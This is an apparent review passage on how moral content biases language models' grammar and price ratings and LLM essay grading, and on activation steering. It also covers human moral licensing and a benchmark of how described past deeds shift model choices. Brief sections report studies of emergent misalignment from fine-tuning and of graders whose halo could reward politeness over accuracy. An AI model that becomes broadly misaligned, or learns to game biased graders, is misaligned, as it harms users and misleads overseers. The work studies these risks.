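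People rated the first set of sentences for morality and grammar on scales from -10 to 10, and their average ratings on the two scales had a correlation of 0.05. For Qwen2.5 7B's ratings, the correlation was 0.46. The model gave a grammar score of -3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which contains no error. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about using "retirement saving" to fund clean water projects, even though "saving" should be "savings".

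The influence went only one way, from morality to the other ratings. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at 0.06 with their grammar ratings, the latter no higher than expected from the human data. Its grammar ratings correlated at 0.72 with people's grammar ratings and at 0.45 with their moral ratings. On the second set, its moral ratings were unaffected by the price of the object, but its price ratings followed the morality of the act more closely than they followed real prices.

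The table gives these correlations for eight of the models. Real prices are on a logarithmic scale.

| Model | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Price ratings with the model's moral ratings | Price ratings with real prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
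| GPT-4o mini | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.96 | -0.01 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Cho and colleagues describe the grammar effect as largely confined to open models, whose weights anyone can download. The recent large closed models distinguish the three kinds of good, but GPT-3.5, an older closed model, had the strongest grammar effect of any chat model they tested, and GPT-OSS 20B, which is open, had almost none. The number of weights did not predict the effect either, and models from the same family tended to resemble each other, which suggests that how developers train a model matters more than its size.

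Some of the price effect may be what Nisbett and Wilson called the weak form of halo, in which a rater who lacks information has to guess. A model that cannot price a Newgate wall clock may rely on the tone of the sentence instead. The models with the most accurate price ratings showed the least moral influence, but this is partly arithmetic. Morality and price are unrelated in the set, so a rating that closely follows one cannot closely follow the other. Inaccurate price ratings are not always influenced by morality, since GPT-4o mini's had a correlation of only 0.48 with real prices and none with its moral ratings.

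The wording of the price question may also have contributed. The instruction was to "rate the sentence in terms of the value of the purchasable good involved", which a weaker model could interpret as a request to rate the deed.

Another possibility is that both wicked acts and bad grammar are rare in text, so a model marks down anything unusual. Cho and colleagues checked this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model. Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings fell as perplexity rose, but its moral ratings were hardly related to perplexity. When they chose versions of the sentences whose perplexity matched across grammar levels, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was still 0.40.

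The human benchmark differs from a classic halo study because one group of people rated morality and another rated grammar, whereas Thorndike's officers scored every quality themselves. Each average also came from about 41 raters, so personal tastes would mostly cancel out. The correlation of 0.05 shows that a sentence's moral content did not shift the average grammar rating, but someone who had to rate both qualities of the same sentence might not have kept them so well apart. The comparison with models is fair in this respect, because the models also rated each quality in response to a separate prompt. The models' price estimates were compared only with shop prices, not with human estimates, so people might also undervalue a watch worn at the scene of a crime.

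### Overlapping directions inside the models

In the open models, Cho and colleagues looked for the same overlap in the activations. They averaged the activations for 48 sentences about very good acts, subtracted the average for 48 about very bad ones, and treated the result as the model's direction for morality. They found directions for grammar and price in the same way. They could then measure each quality in a test sentence by how far its activations lay along the matching direction, without asking the model for a rating.

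In one of Qwen2.5 7B's middle-to-late layers, the readings for morality and grammar had a correlation of 0.75 across the 68 sentences. Moral content again affected the grammar readings, but not the other way around. Three models showed the overlap both with and without instruction training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, so this training did not create the overlap, though it could still strengthen it.

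A one-way effect looks like evidence for a salient quality that influences the others and gets little influence in return. But two overlapping directions produce nearly the same pattern with no special role for either. Suppose the directions for morality and grammar have a cosine similarity of 0.2, and a sentence's activations are the sum of its moral value $M$ along one direction and its grammatical value $G$ along the other. The two readings are then

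$$\text{grammar reading} = G + 0.2M, \qquad \text{moral reading} = M + 0.2G.$$

The overlap is the same in both. Now suppose that moral value varies three times as much as grammatical value from sentence to sentence, and independently of it. The grammar reading then correlates at 0.51 with moral value and 0.86 with grammatical value, while the moral reading correlates at about 1 with moral value and 0.07 with grammatical value. These invented numbers come close to the measured pattern. The one-way effect may therefore mean only that kidney donations and terrorist attacks change a model's activations much more than a misplaced plural does.

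To check that the morality direction affects the ratings, Cho and colleagues changed the activations while the models were answering. If $d$ is the direction, with length 1, and $x$ the activations, the intervention replaces $x$ with

$$x' = x - \alpha\,(d \cdot x)\,d.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the part of $x$ along the direction. Cho and colleagues found that this did not work reliably, so they used $\alpha = 2$, which reverses that part. After the reversal, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and its grammar ratings also moved closer to people's. Results for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B were consistent with these. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as animal size, did not change consistently.

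This is good evidence that the moral direction causally affects the other ratings, but it is less clear how. In the worked example, reversing the moral part would turn the grammar reading into roughly $G - 0.2M$, which is as far off as before in the opposite direction, so the improvement needs some further explanation. Perhaps the direction captures only part of the moral information, and reversing that part cancels the rest. The 0.55 figure also comes from the best of many layers, and the effect varied across layers.

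The results for price were odder than those for grammar. In an early layer of Qwen2.5 7B, moral and price readings had a correlation of 0.37. Eight layers later the correlation was -0.80, so sentences about better acts tended to give lower price readings. Whether morality and price lie close together in a model therefore depends on the layer examined.

### Language models as graders

Developers and schools increasingly use language models to mark written work, often on several criteria at once, which is the classic setting for a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited 12 models from four companies, with hypotheses and methods fixed before data collection. The models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has five criteria, and 11 of them also marked 1,400 English essays. Each model marked each of its essays three times.

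Good writers tend to do well on all five criteria, so raw correlations between the marks are weak evidence of halo. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each mark from the quality of the essay, the severity of the grader and the difficulty of the criterion. The residual is the difference between the actual mark and the prediction. If a grader's residuals on the five criteria rise and fall together, something other than the essay's estimated quality is causing it. Sunkavalli used the average correlation between the residuals as the measure of halo.

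The 12 models averaged 0.264. The planned comparison was with trained human raters of two sets of English essays, whose values ranged from 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and were about 0.26 on the other. Compared with the pooled human figure of 0.148, the models passed the threshold for excess halo by only 0.016. But the models had marked Portuguese essays on different criteria, so Sunkavalli had them mark the two English sets on the same traits as the human raters.

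That check reversed the result. On the first set, the models scored from 0.07 to 0.36 and the two human raters scored 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the models scored from 0.27 to 0.58 and the humans scored 0.53 and 0.59. No model exceeded the human rater with the stronger halo on either set. Sunkavalli treats the question as open, partly because the check came after the planned result was known. The check might never have been run if the planned result had favoured the models.

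The same human raters, marking the same essays, had halo values of 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only humans and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the language models. This is probably because the estimate of an essay's quality depends on who is marking it. With 11 language models and two people in the calculation, the language models largely determine that estimate. A person who likes an essay more than they do will then have positive residuals on every trait, which the method counts as halo. Sunkavalli warns that halo figures are not comparable across studies with different calibrations or marking schemes.

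Graders within one calibration can still be compared with each other. On the Portuguese essays, the five versions of Claude Sonnet and Opus had values between 0.15 and 0.22. Other product lines changed more between versions. Amazon's Nova Lite rose from 0.25 to 0.49 in its successor, while Meta's Llama fell from 0.38 in Llama 3.3 to 0.16 in Llama 4. A halo measured in one version may therefore not be the same in the next.

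Sunkavalli also tested a simple remedy, having six of the models mark each criterion in a separate call. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. In a single call, a model generates its later marks with the earlier ones in view, so some of the halo is spillover from context. The rest must come from the essay or from the fitted quality estimates. Separate questions don't remove everything, since Cho and colleagues asked about each quality separately and still found moral content in the ratings of grammar and price.

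### Attractive faces and famous names

Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, repeated the beauty-filter experiment with models that can read images, using the same pairs of photographs. They showed seven open models one face at a time and had them choose between two descriptions, such as "confident" and "insecure". They asked each question with the options in every order, since order alone can change a model's answer.

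In 33 of the 91 questions, the choice was between a good trait and its opposite. The filter made a statistically significant difference in about 93% of these, averaged over the seven models (the abstract gives 95%). In all but four of the significant cases, the filtered face got the good trait more often. The effect therefore runs in the same direction in models as in humans.

It is harder to say whether the human halo effect predicts the size of the models' errors. The headline figure is the number of questions with a detectable difference, and with 462 faces in each condition, even a small difference can be detectable. The models also had only a photograph to judge from and could not decline to answer, so this is again the weak form of halo. The largest of the seven models had 13 billion weights, and the photographs' terms of use did not allow the experimenters to send them to closed models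 such as GPT-4. The result may therefore not hold for the strongest systems, which were also the best at separating moral content from grammar and price.

A prestigious name can have a similar effect on reviewers. Human reviewers who know who wrote a paper sometimes favour famous authors and top universities, though the strength of this bias varies by field, according to the literature review in *Need or Reputation?* (2026). *Prestige over merit* (2025) gave a language model identical manuscripts with different author details. Papers from less prestigious institutions got lower scores for quality in every field. Revealing the authors' identities also reduced recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rejection rate.

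When the same audit had the model write CVs for imaginary academics, the model gave those at prestigious institutions more tenure, more publications and more impact, often by a larger margin than in real life. The prestige effect may therefore come from an association between institutions and ability. This would fit the explanation of halo effects as the result of beliefs about which traits go together. In that case, the effect should shrink when the grader has good direct evidence of quality. But the model had each manuscript to judge, so either it used that evidence poorly or something besides the association contributes to the effect.

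Language models sometimes show a weaker halo effect than people. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested how much an expert witness's credentials affected ratings of how likely a death sentence was. The difference was 1.5 points on a ten-point scale in the human benchmark, but ranged from 0.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.6 for ChatGPT 5 Thinking in the models. However, ratings within models were very unstable, ranging from 3 to 9, so a credential effect of a few tenths of a point is small relative to the noise.

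Such instability is common. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that changing a question's wording, its context or the model could shift labels by 12 to 85 percentage points. A halo measured with one wording of a question may therefore not appear with another.

### From judgement to training

A halo effect in a grader can change a model's behaviour if developers train the model on the grades. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note that language models now score answers against lists of criteria, both for benchmarks and as rewards in training. If a grader gives answers higher marks for accuracy because they are polite, training on those marks will reward politeness. The model may then become politer without becoming more accurate, even if its activations represent the two qualities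 separately.

Adding more judges may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models with Jev, a specialised classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. Where Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. On criteria with graded levels, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. A halo effect may not be the cause, since noisy labels or a shared tendency to mark low would produce the same pattern. But if the judges do share a halo effect, averaging their marks will not remove it.

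Cho and colleagues suggest a more direct link between judgement and spillover from training. They propose that the effects of fine-tuning on one kind of harm spread to other kinds because the model's representations of different values are already close together before fine-tuning. They suspect that this closeness comes from the word "good", which people use for deeds, meals and sentences alike, so a model trained to predict text learns similar representations for all of them. Soligo and colleagues had already argued that a common direction underlies misalignment from different datasets. Cho and colleagues add the idea that the overlap exists before fine-tuning, so an experimenter could measure it in advance and use it to forecast the result.

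Cho and colleagues leave testing the conjecture to future work, but it implies several predictions, and some existing results on fine-tuning are relevant to them.

The most obvious prediction is that models with more entanglement should show more emergent misalignment after the same fine-tuning. The available evidence seems to point the other way. Betley and colleagues found more broad misalignment in stronger models, while Cho and colleagues found that entanglement was generally weak in the larger closed models. The two groups did not test the same models under the same conditions, so this is far from decisive. A strong model may also have overlapping representations but correct for them when it gives a rating. Embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn text into lists of numbers, do show the overlap, but they are separate products from the chat models, so this is only weak evidence.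 Open models would give a better test, because an experimenter could measure the overlap in their activations, fine-tune them all on the same bad examples, and see whether the most entangled ones changed most.

The conjecture should also predict which behaviours change within a single model. If the direction for morality lies closer to the one for grammar than to the one for price, training on bad deeds should damage judgements of grammar more than judgements of price. The forecast would rank the qualities, and a rank correlation could compare that ranking with the measured changes. The experimenter would have to choose the layer in advance. In Qwen2.5 7B, morality and price have a positive relation in one layer and a strong negative one in another, so an experimenter who chose afterwards could fit either outcome.

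A sharper test is to compare spread from morals to grammar with spread from grammar to morals. Suppose that fine-tuning mostly shifts a model's activations along one direction, and take the earlier numbers, where the overlap is 0.2 and moral value varies three times as much as grammar. Training that lowers the moral reading by one standard deviation (3 units) then also lowers the grammar reading by 0.6 standard deviations, while training that lowers the grammar reading by one standard deviation lowers the moral reading by only 0.07 standard deviations. So if the overlap works in training as it does in ratings, teaching a model cruelty should harm its grammar much more than teaching it bad grammar harms its morals.

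Insecure code seems to fit the prediction even though its faults are technical. The teaching control contained the same faults but largely lost the broad effect, which suggests that the moral fault of harming an unsuspecting user is what spread. The chemistry answers that Zhang and colleagues used are harder to reconcile with the prediction, because the badly rated ones did more harm than the well-rated ones. If their faults were mostly non-moral, then ordinary low quality spread into moral behaviour. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune one copy of a model on kind, accurate answers full of grammatical errors, another on the same answers without the errors, and a third on cruel answers in perfect English, then measure all three on morality, grammar and price.

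If closeness causes the spread, moving the kinds of good apart before fine-tuning should also reduce it. Zhao and colleagues did the opposite with contexts and found that bringing two prompts closer together made flattery spread more widely. Reversing a direction is not yet enough to separate values, because the intervention that improved Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings also cut the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68 when applied in the middle layers.

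## Moral licensing and moral consistency in people

Stimulus generalization and the halo effect each have a usual direction, but the influence of one moral act on the next does not. Someone who has just given to charity may feel free to ignore the next appeal (moral licensing), or she may see herself as generous and give again (moral consistency). Predicting what she will do requires knowing something more about her or her situation, and psychologists have proposed many factors that might matter.

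Experiments on the two effects use the same design. Some participants perform, recall or imagine a good act, while a control group does something neutral. Both groups then get a chance to behave well or badly, and the experimenters compare them. Other experiments start from a bad act, and psychologists call it moral compensation when people then behave better than the controls.

If people who recall a good deed give £3 to charity and people who recall a bad one give £5, the good deed may have lowered giving, the bad deed may have raised it, or both may have happened. Only a comparison with a neutral group that recalled neither can show which.

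### The cement company

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, asked 200 Princeton students to imagine running a small cement company that needed someone to negotiate with builders and foremen. The scenario described harsh bargaining and clients who would ignore anyone unsure of the technical details. The students rated whether the job better suited a man or a woman on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no difference and higher numbers favoured a man.

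Two groups of students had first marked five statements about women as right or wrong. One group read claims about "most" women, for instance that most women are not really smart, and the other read the same claims about "some" women. Claims about most women are easier to reject, and the first group rejected an average of 4.15, compared with 2.49 in the second. The first group had therefore given themselves a better record as non-sexists. A third group saw no statements.

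The students who had rejected the "most" claims favoured a man more strongly (4.8) than the "some" group (4.3) or the group without statements (4.5). The difference came entirely from the men, whose averages were 5.1, 4.4 and 4.6 in the same order, while the women's hardly differed between groups. Monin and Miller suspected that the statements had insulted the women instead of making them feel good about themselves. Merely reading the sexist claims did not cause the change in a further 39 men, who rated how ambiguous the claims were without accepting or rejecting them.

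A second experiment avoided the insulting statements. Students chose one of five applicants for a consulting job, and the best qualified was a White man, a White woman or an African American man, depending on the group. They then answered the cement question, or a similar one about whether a White officer would suit a police force with racist staff. Students whose best-qualified applicant was a woman or an African American man favoured a man or a White officer more strongly (4.8 against 4.4), and this time the effect was similar in men and women.

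Choosing the best candidate shows very little about a person's prejudices, so the students earned their licence easily. It is also debatable how badly they behaved. Monin and Miller thought the credentials had made the students less worried about expressing a view they already held, not more prejudiced.

### Credits and credentials

*Moral Self-Licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) describes the two main accounts of why a good deed might have this effect. On the moral credits account, a good deed adds to a person's moral balance and a bad one subtracts from it. People try to keep the balance near a level at which they feel decent enough, so someone with a surplus can allow themselves a lapse. The bad act still counts as bad, but the earlier deed offsets it. This account also explains compensation, since people who have fallen below that level have a reason to do some good.

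On the moral credentials account, a good deed changes how the next act looks. A manager who has just hired a woman can prefer a man for the next post and see the choice as a judgement about the job, because he has evidence that he isn't sexist. Relying on that evidence doesn't use it up, so he still has it the next time.

The accounts differ in when licensing should occur. Credentials should license a second act only if it is open to interpretation and in the same domain as the first, since a record of hiring women does not make theft look innocent. Credits should work across domains too, so a week of volunteering could make someone feel free to pad an expenses claim. Later versions of the credits account make an exception for obvious hypocrisy, so a man who has campaigned against sexism should not feel free to be blatantly sexist.

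Both accounts leave open whether people's own opinion of themselves matters or other people's opinion of them. In Monin and Miller's third experiment, some students earned their credentials in front of one experimenter and then answered the police question for another, who knew nothing about the first task. Their answers averaged 4.8, almost the same as the 4.9 of students who did both tasks for one experimenter, while students without credentials averaged 4.2. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly through people's view of themselves. But only 30 students took part, about ten per group.

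In experiments by Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, people who expected to do something that might look racist, such as turning down a Black job candidate, first tried to show that they were not racist. Outside the laboratory, an observer might think that such a good act led to the dubious one that followed, when the person had done it because they were already planning the dubious one.

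### Consistency

The main evidence for consistency comes from studies of a sales technique called the foot in the door, which Freedman and Fraser introduced to psychology in 1966. An experimenter makes a request so small that most people agree, such as wearing a badge for a good cause, and later makes a larger one. People who agreed to the small request tend to agree to the larger one more often than people who receive only the larger request.

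The usual explanation for moral consistency is self-perception. According to Daryl Bem's theory, people learn about their own attitudes partly by watching what they do, much as they learn about other people's. Someone who has signed a petition concludes that she cares about the cause and then acts accordingly. An act should reveal more about a person if it took some effort, and it should guide only related choices. The credentials account is very similar, since it also holds that people draw a favourable conclusion about themselves from what they have done. However, it holds that they use this conclusion to justify questionable behaviour, whereas the self-perception account holds that they try to live up to it.

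In 2015 Daniel Effron and Paul Conway proposed that good deeds should lead to consistency when they bring a person's moral identity to mind, and to licensing when the person thinks only about the deed. The proposal is sensible but hard to apply, as results from one common task show. Participants write about themselves using words such as "fair" and "generous". Sachdeva and colleagues (2009) found that this made people give less to charity than controls did, while Aquino and colleagues (2009) found that it made people behave better. In 2014 Irene Blanken and three co-authors ran larger experiments and found no effect in either direction.

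### Proposed moderators

*Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (Mullen and Monin, 2016) groups the conditions that might determine which effect occurs into five themes: how abstractly people think about the first act, whether they see it as progress or as commitment, how far they identify with the cause, whether they reflect on their values, and how ambiguous the second act is. People who connect the first act with their values should tend to be consistent. People who think concretely about what they have achieved should tend to license themselves, provided the second act does not blatantly threaten an identity they cherish.

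Conway and Peetz (2012) tested whether the effect of remembering a past deed depends on how abstractly people think about it. Recent events come to mind in concrete detail and distant ones more abstractly, so they asked people to recall good or bad deeds from one period or the other. People who recalled a recent good deed gave less to charity than people who recalled a recent bad one, whereas people who recalled distant deeds acted consistently with them.

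Cornelissen and colleagues (2013) had some people think about past conduct in terms of its consequences and others in terms of rules and values. A focus on consequences led to balancing, while a focus on rules led to consistency, even after bad deeds. People who considered a past unethical act in light of their values later cheated more than people who had recalled something neutral. They also shared less money in a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum.

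A person who sees an hour of recycling as progress towards a green life may feel able to rest, while one who sees it as a sign of commitment has a reason to continue. Other researchers have reported that licensing depends on whether the acts are public, or on how easily people can rationalise the second act.

Each of these findings comes mostly from one or a few experiments, and replications have not supported them well, though together they look like a usable theory. Rotella and Barclay (2020) repeated Conway and Peetz's comparison of recent deeds and added a neutral group. People who recalled a good deed gave more than those who recalled a bad one and more than the neutral group. This is moral consistency, although recalling recent deeds should have produced licensing.

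### The size of the effect

To compare results across experiments, psychologists divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. The result is called $d$, or $g$ after a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an effect of $d = 0.31$. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, and no other moderator they tested made a difference. The average study had about 81 participants. By the usual formula, an experiment needs roughly 330 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31, so most of these studies should have missed the effect even if it was real. The many successes reported from such small samples suggest that many failures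 went unpublished.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, re-examined the slightly larger collection of studies from a second meta-analysis, which had found an average effect of 0.32. They first corrected errors in the data, which lowered the average to 0.27. In one case, the original report had mislabelled standard errors as standard deviations, which inflated an effect of about 0.5 to above 3.

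Kuper and Bott then used two methods to correct for missing studies. The first, PET-PEESE, relies on the fact that small studies reach statistical significance only when their effects happen to be large. If journals prefer significant results, published effects will be smaller in larger studies. PET-PEESE fits a line to this trend and extends it to a study with no sampling error, to estimate what an infinitely large study would find. The second method, a selection model, estimates how much less likely non-significant results are to be published and adjusts for the difference. PET-PEESE gave an effect of -0.05, indistinguishable from zero, and the selection model gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the first estimate may be too low and the second too high.

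The line-fitting method cast doubt on ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, before large replications found no effect. But it can also overcorrect, as it did with licensing.

The relevant figures come from Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, published in *Psychological Bulletin*. Among their studies in which people did a good act and then had a chance to do something wrong, the fitted line was approximately

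$$g = -0.04 + 1.34 \times \text{standard error}.$$

The standard error of a two-group experiment with $N$ participants is about $2/\sqrt{N}$. An experiment with 100 people should therefore show an effect of about 0.23, and one with more than 3,000 should show almost none. The largest experiment in the set, a multi-site replication of Monin and Miller's first study, had more than 3,000 participants and found an effect of 0.15. That effect is small but about four standard errors above zero, so licensing of this kind probably exists.

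The effect in the replications is much weaker than the 0.87 that Ferguson and colleagues give for the original. The published test gives about 0.87 for the men alone. The women showed no effect, so leaving them out may explain part of the drop. Two other large sets of replications, with 801 and 1,274 participants, found no licensing. The larger set followed up a well-known claim by Mazar and Zhong that people who buy green products then cheat more.

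### Both effects in one analysis

Earlier meta-analyses of moral licensing included only experiments whose researchers had predicted licensing, so they left out most studies of moral consistency, even those with a similar design. Ferguson and colleagues instead selected experiments by their design. They collected 217 effects from 31,242 participants for experiments in which the first act was good, and 132 effects from 14,443 participants for those in which it was bad.

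Across all the good first acts, the average effect was 0.04, where positive numbers mean licensing and negative numbers mean consistency. The two effects cancel each other out in this average. Licensing appeared when the second choice was a chance to do wrong, such as cheating (0.25). Consistency appeared in foot-in-the-door studies with charitable or helpful requests (-0.44). In studies outside that tradition that gave people a chance to do something good, the average was 0.03.

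After a bad first act, people compensated by doing more good (0.27). Going on to do more wrong is the human pattern closest to emergent misalignment, but people did not reliably do this. The average across only 18 effects was -0.02, with a wide margin of error.

Ferguson and colleagues also tested the theories, and none did well. Because experiments rarely measure how ambiguous an act seems to the person doing it, the researchers treated failures to do good as ambiguous and active wrongdoing as blatant. On the credits account, licensing should be absent when someone commits a blatant wrong in the same domain as the good deed, and present in all other cases. Instead, the effect was 0.25 where the theory predicted none and -0.03 where it predicted licensing. For the credentials account, the conditions that should have produced licensing produced consistency (-0.16).

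Those tests depend on accurate coding, and the cement company question was coded as a blatant wrong although Monin and Miller had designed it to be ambiguous. When Ferguson and colleagues reclassified the studies by whether a participant could plausibly explain the act away, all the averages moved close to zero. This supports neither theory, but it removes the result that most sharply contradicted the credits theory.

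Explanations based on self-perception and moral identity also predicted the results poorly. Neither a shared domain nor a real, effortful first act made consistency more likely once the analysis accounted for overlap between the categories. Studies that directed people to their identity or values had an average effect of -0.06, and those that directed them to the deed itself averaged 0.04, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Coders can't know what participants were thinking, so this is weak evidence against each individual finding. It is stronger evidence that nobody can yet predict the direction of a new experiment's result from a description of its moderators.

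Only two features predicted the results independently: whether the second act was good or bad, and whether the experimenters had called their study a foot-in-the-door study. The label itself is not a psychological cause, but foot-in-the-door studies always ask for help twice and make the second request larger, and either of these practices might matter. So might the kind of result that researchers in each tradition expected and published. Temptation is another possible explanation. Cheating brings a reward that skipping a donation does not, so people may search their past for an excuse only when they want one.

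### Being watched

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, argue that licensing protects people's reputation more than their self-image. Once others think well of someone, she can relax a little without losing their good opinion. In the paper's meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, the licensing effect was 0.65 when others could see what participants did and 0.13 when nobody could.

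After a correction for publication bias that averaged many models, the licensing effect was 0.51 when people were observed, and the data were about nine times as likely if licensing was real as if it was not. Without observers the effect was -0.01, and the data were about nine times as likely if licensing was not real. This could explain why so many replications failed, since many took place online, where nobody is watching.

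Observation is the most promising of the moderators, because the researchers registered the prediction in advance and the gap is large. But the estimate with observers depends on 11 effects from 546 people, and its uncertainty interval runs from zero to 0.79. If licensing works through reputation, the observer must also know about the good deed. Monin and Miller's third experiment found licensing even when the observer did not know, though in a very small sample. Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies with one audience and studies with two, though few studies had used two.

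The table gives the main estimates before and after correction. Positive numbers mean people switched between good and bad (licensing or compensation), and negative numbers mean they were consistent. Where there are two corrected values, the first comes from the fitted line and the second from the selection model.

| Evidence | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Kuper and Bott: licensing studies | 0.27 | -0.05 or 0.18 |
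| Ferguson and colleagues: good act, then a chance to do wrong | 0.25 | -0.04 or 0.00 |
| Ferguson and colleagues: helpful request, then a larger one | -0.44 | -0.47 (selection model; the line showed no bias) |
| Ferguson and colleagues: bad act, then a chance to do good | 0.27 | -0.01 or 0.12 |
| Rotella and colleagues: licensing, observed | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Rotella and colleagues: licensing, unobserved | 0.13 | -0.01 |

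### Three meanings of moral spillover

Psychologists also use "moral spillover" in at least three senses. In Mullen and Nadler's work (2008), it means that people who see their moral convictions violated become more likely to do wrong in some unrelated matter. The violation can happen to them or around them, and they need not have done anything themselves. Ferguson and colleagues excluded experiments based on other people's behaviour, so their averages don't measure this effect.

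Environmental researchers call the influence of one green act on others "spillover", and Maki and colleagues published a meta-analysis of spillover studies in 2019. Spillover is licensing or consistency within a single domain, and the experimental results are similarly mixed. In one experiment, people whom experimenters had induced to recycle later gave more support to a green fund on their campus. In another, people who had chosen environmentally friendly products later reported stronger intentions to act greenly, though people can report intentions without acting on them.

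In the third sense, blame spreads from a wrongdoer to other members of the same group. This changes the observer's judgement but not necessarily anyone's conduct, so it is closer to the generalization of attitudes in BeanFest than to licensing. Results about one sense don't support predictions about another without further evidence.

### Forecasts about people

The best-supported prediction from this literature is that people who have agreed to a small helpful request will be more willing to agree to a larger one. But the foot-in-the-door studies are small, averaging about 90 participants, and Ferguson and colleagues knew of no large replication of those using helpful requests. Licensing is less certain. It is plausible when people can see one another and have a tempting opportunity to do wrong, and about as likely as not otherwise. Compensation after a bad act may be real but small.

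Results also vary from one setting to another, which the averages don't show. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that the true effect of a good act on later wrongdoing averages 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.23 across studies. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one setting in seven would show consistency instead of licensing. For helpful requests, about one in ten would go in the unexpected direction. If the corrected estimate of licensing is right and the average is near zero, licensing and consistency are about equally common.

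All of these experiments measured the second act in the same session as the first, so they support predictions about the next hour at most, not about lasting changes in character. The effect may also depend on culture. One meta-analysis found licensing in North American and Western European samples and consistency in Southeast Asian ones, but it included only five Southeast Asian studies.

Forecasts about individuals are even weaker. With an effect of 0.44, a randomly chosen person who has agreed to the small request will be more helpful than a control about 62% of the time. With an effect of 0.25, a person who has just done good will behave worse than a control about 57% of the time.

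## How past conduct changes a language model's later choices

Licensing and consistency both begin with an act that a person remembers. A language model's past conduct can be described in the prompt or built into its weights by training. Describing good deeds in the prompt makes the model's next choice somewhat better, while describing bad deeds has little effect. Training on bad conduct, however, can worsen the model's answers to unrelated questions.

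### Conduct described in the prompt

*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) introduces MoralLedger, a test of how a described past affects a model's decisions. In a typical item, the model reads "You are Alex", a record of something Alex did last week, and a decision Alex has to make. For example, a utility company has credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and Alex can return all, half or none of it. The choice Alex faces stays the same while the record changes between a good act, a bad act and a neutral one such as "having an opinion".

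The acts come from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday behaviour that people had rated for morality. La Cava and Tagarelli took 120 good, 120 neutral and 120 bad acts on which at least 80% of the raters agreed. They grouped these into 120 sets, each with one act of each kind, and paired every set with three of 120 decisions. With three histories for each of the 360 pairs, this gives 1,080 items. The behavioural results come from a held-out third of the items.

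The model must answer with a single letter, and La Cava and Tagarelli read off the probability it gives to each of the three letters. They average over three versions of every prompt in which the letters change places, so that a model with a liking for "A" does not look virtuous. With $P$ for the probability of the most moral option, the effects are

$$\Delta_{\text{good}} = P(\text{after a good act}) - P(\text{after a neutral act}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{bad}} = P(\text{after a bad act}) - P(\text{after a neutral act}).$$

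A positive $\Delta_{\text{good}}$ resembles consistency, and a negative one resembles licensing. A negative $\Delta_{\text{bad}}$ resembles consistency with a bad deed, and a positive one resembles compensation. The neutral record serves the same purpose as the control group in experiments on people.

The table gives the effects in percentage points for the eight open models they tested.

| Model | Good against neutral | Bad against neutral | Good against bad |
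|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2 | -2.2 | +5.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3 | -1.9 | +5.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 | -1.5 | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 | -0.5 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1 | -1.0 | +5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7 | -5.6 | +15.4 |

No model showed licensing. In all eight, the moral choice became more likely after a good act, although the change was close to zero in the smallest. The increase was distinguishable from chance in five: both Gemma models, both Llama models and Ministral. It was also distinguishable from chance in five when measured as the log odds of the moral choice, but OLMo 2 1B replaced Gemma 2 2B, so the exact list deserves little weight.

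The changes in probabilities after a single bad act could all have been due to chance. La Cava and Tagarelli describe Ministral's result as compensation, but its margin of error includes zero. They also tested records with up to three acts. Adding good acts generally increased the effect, while adding bad ones changed little except in Qwen and Ministral, which moved towards the moral choice.

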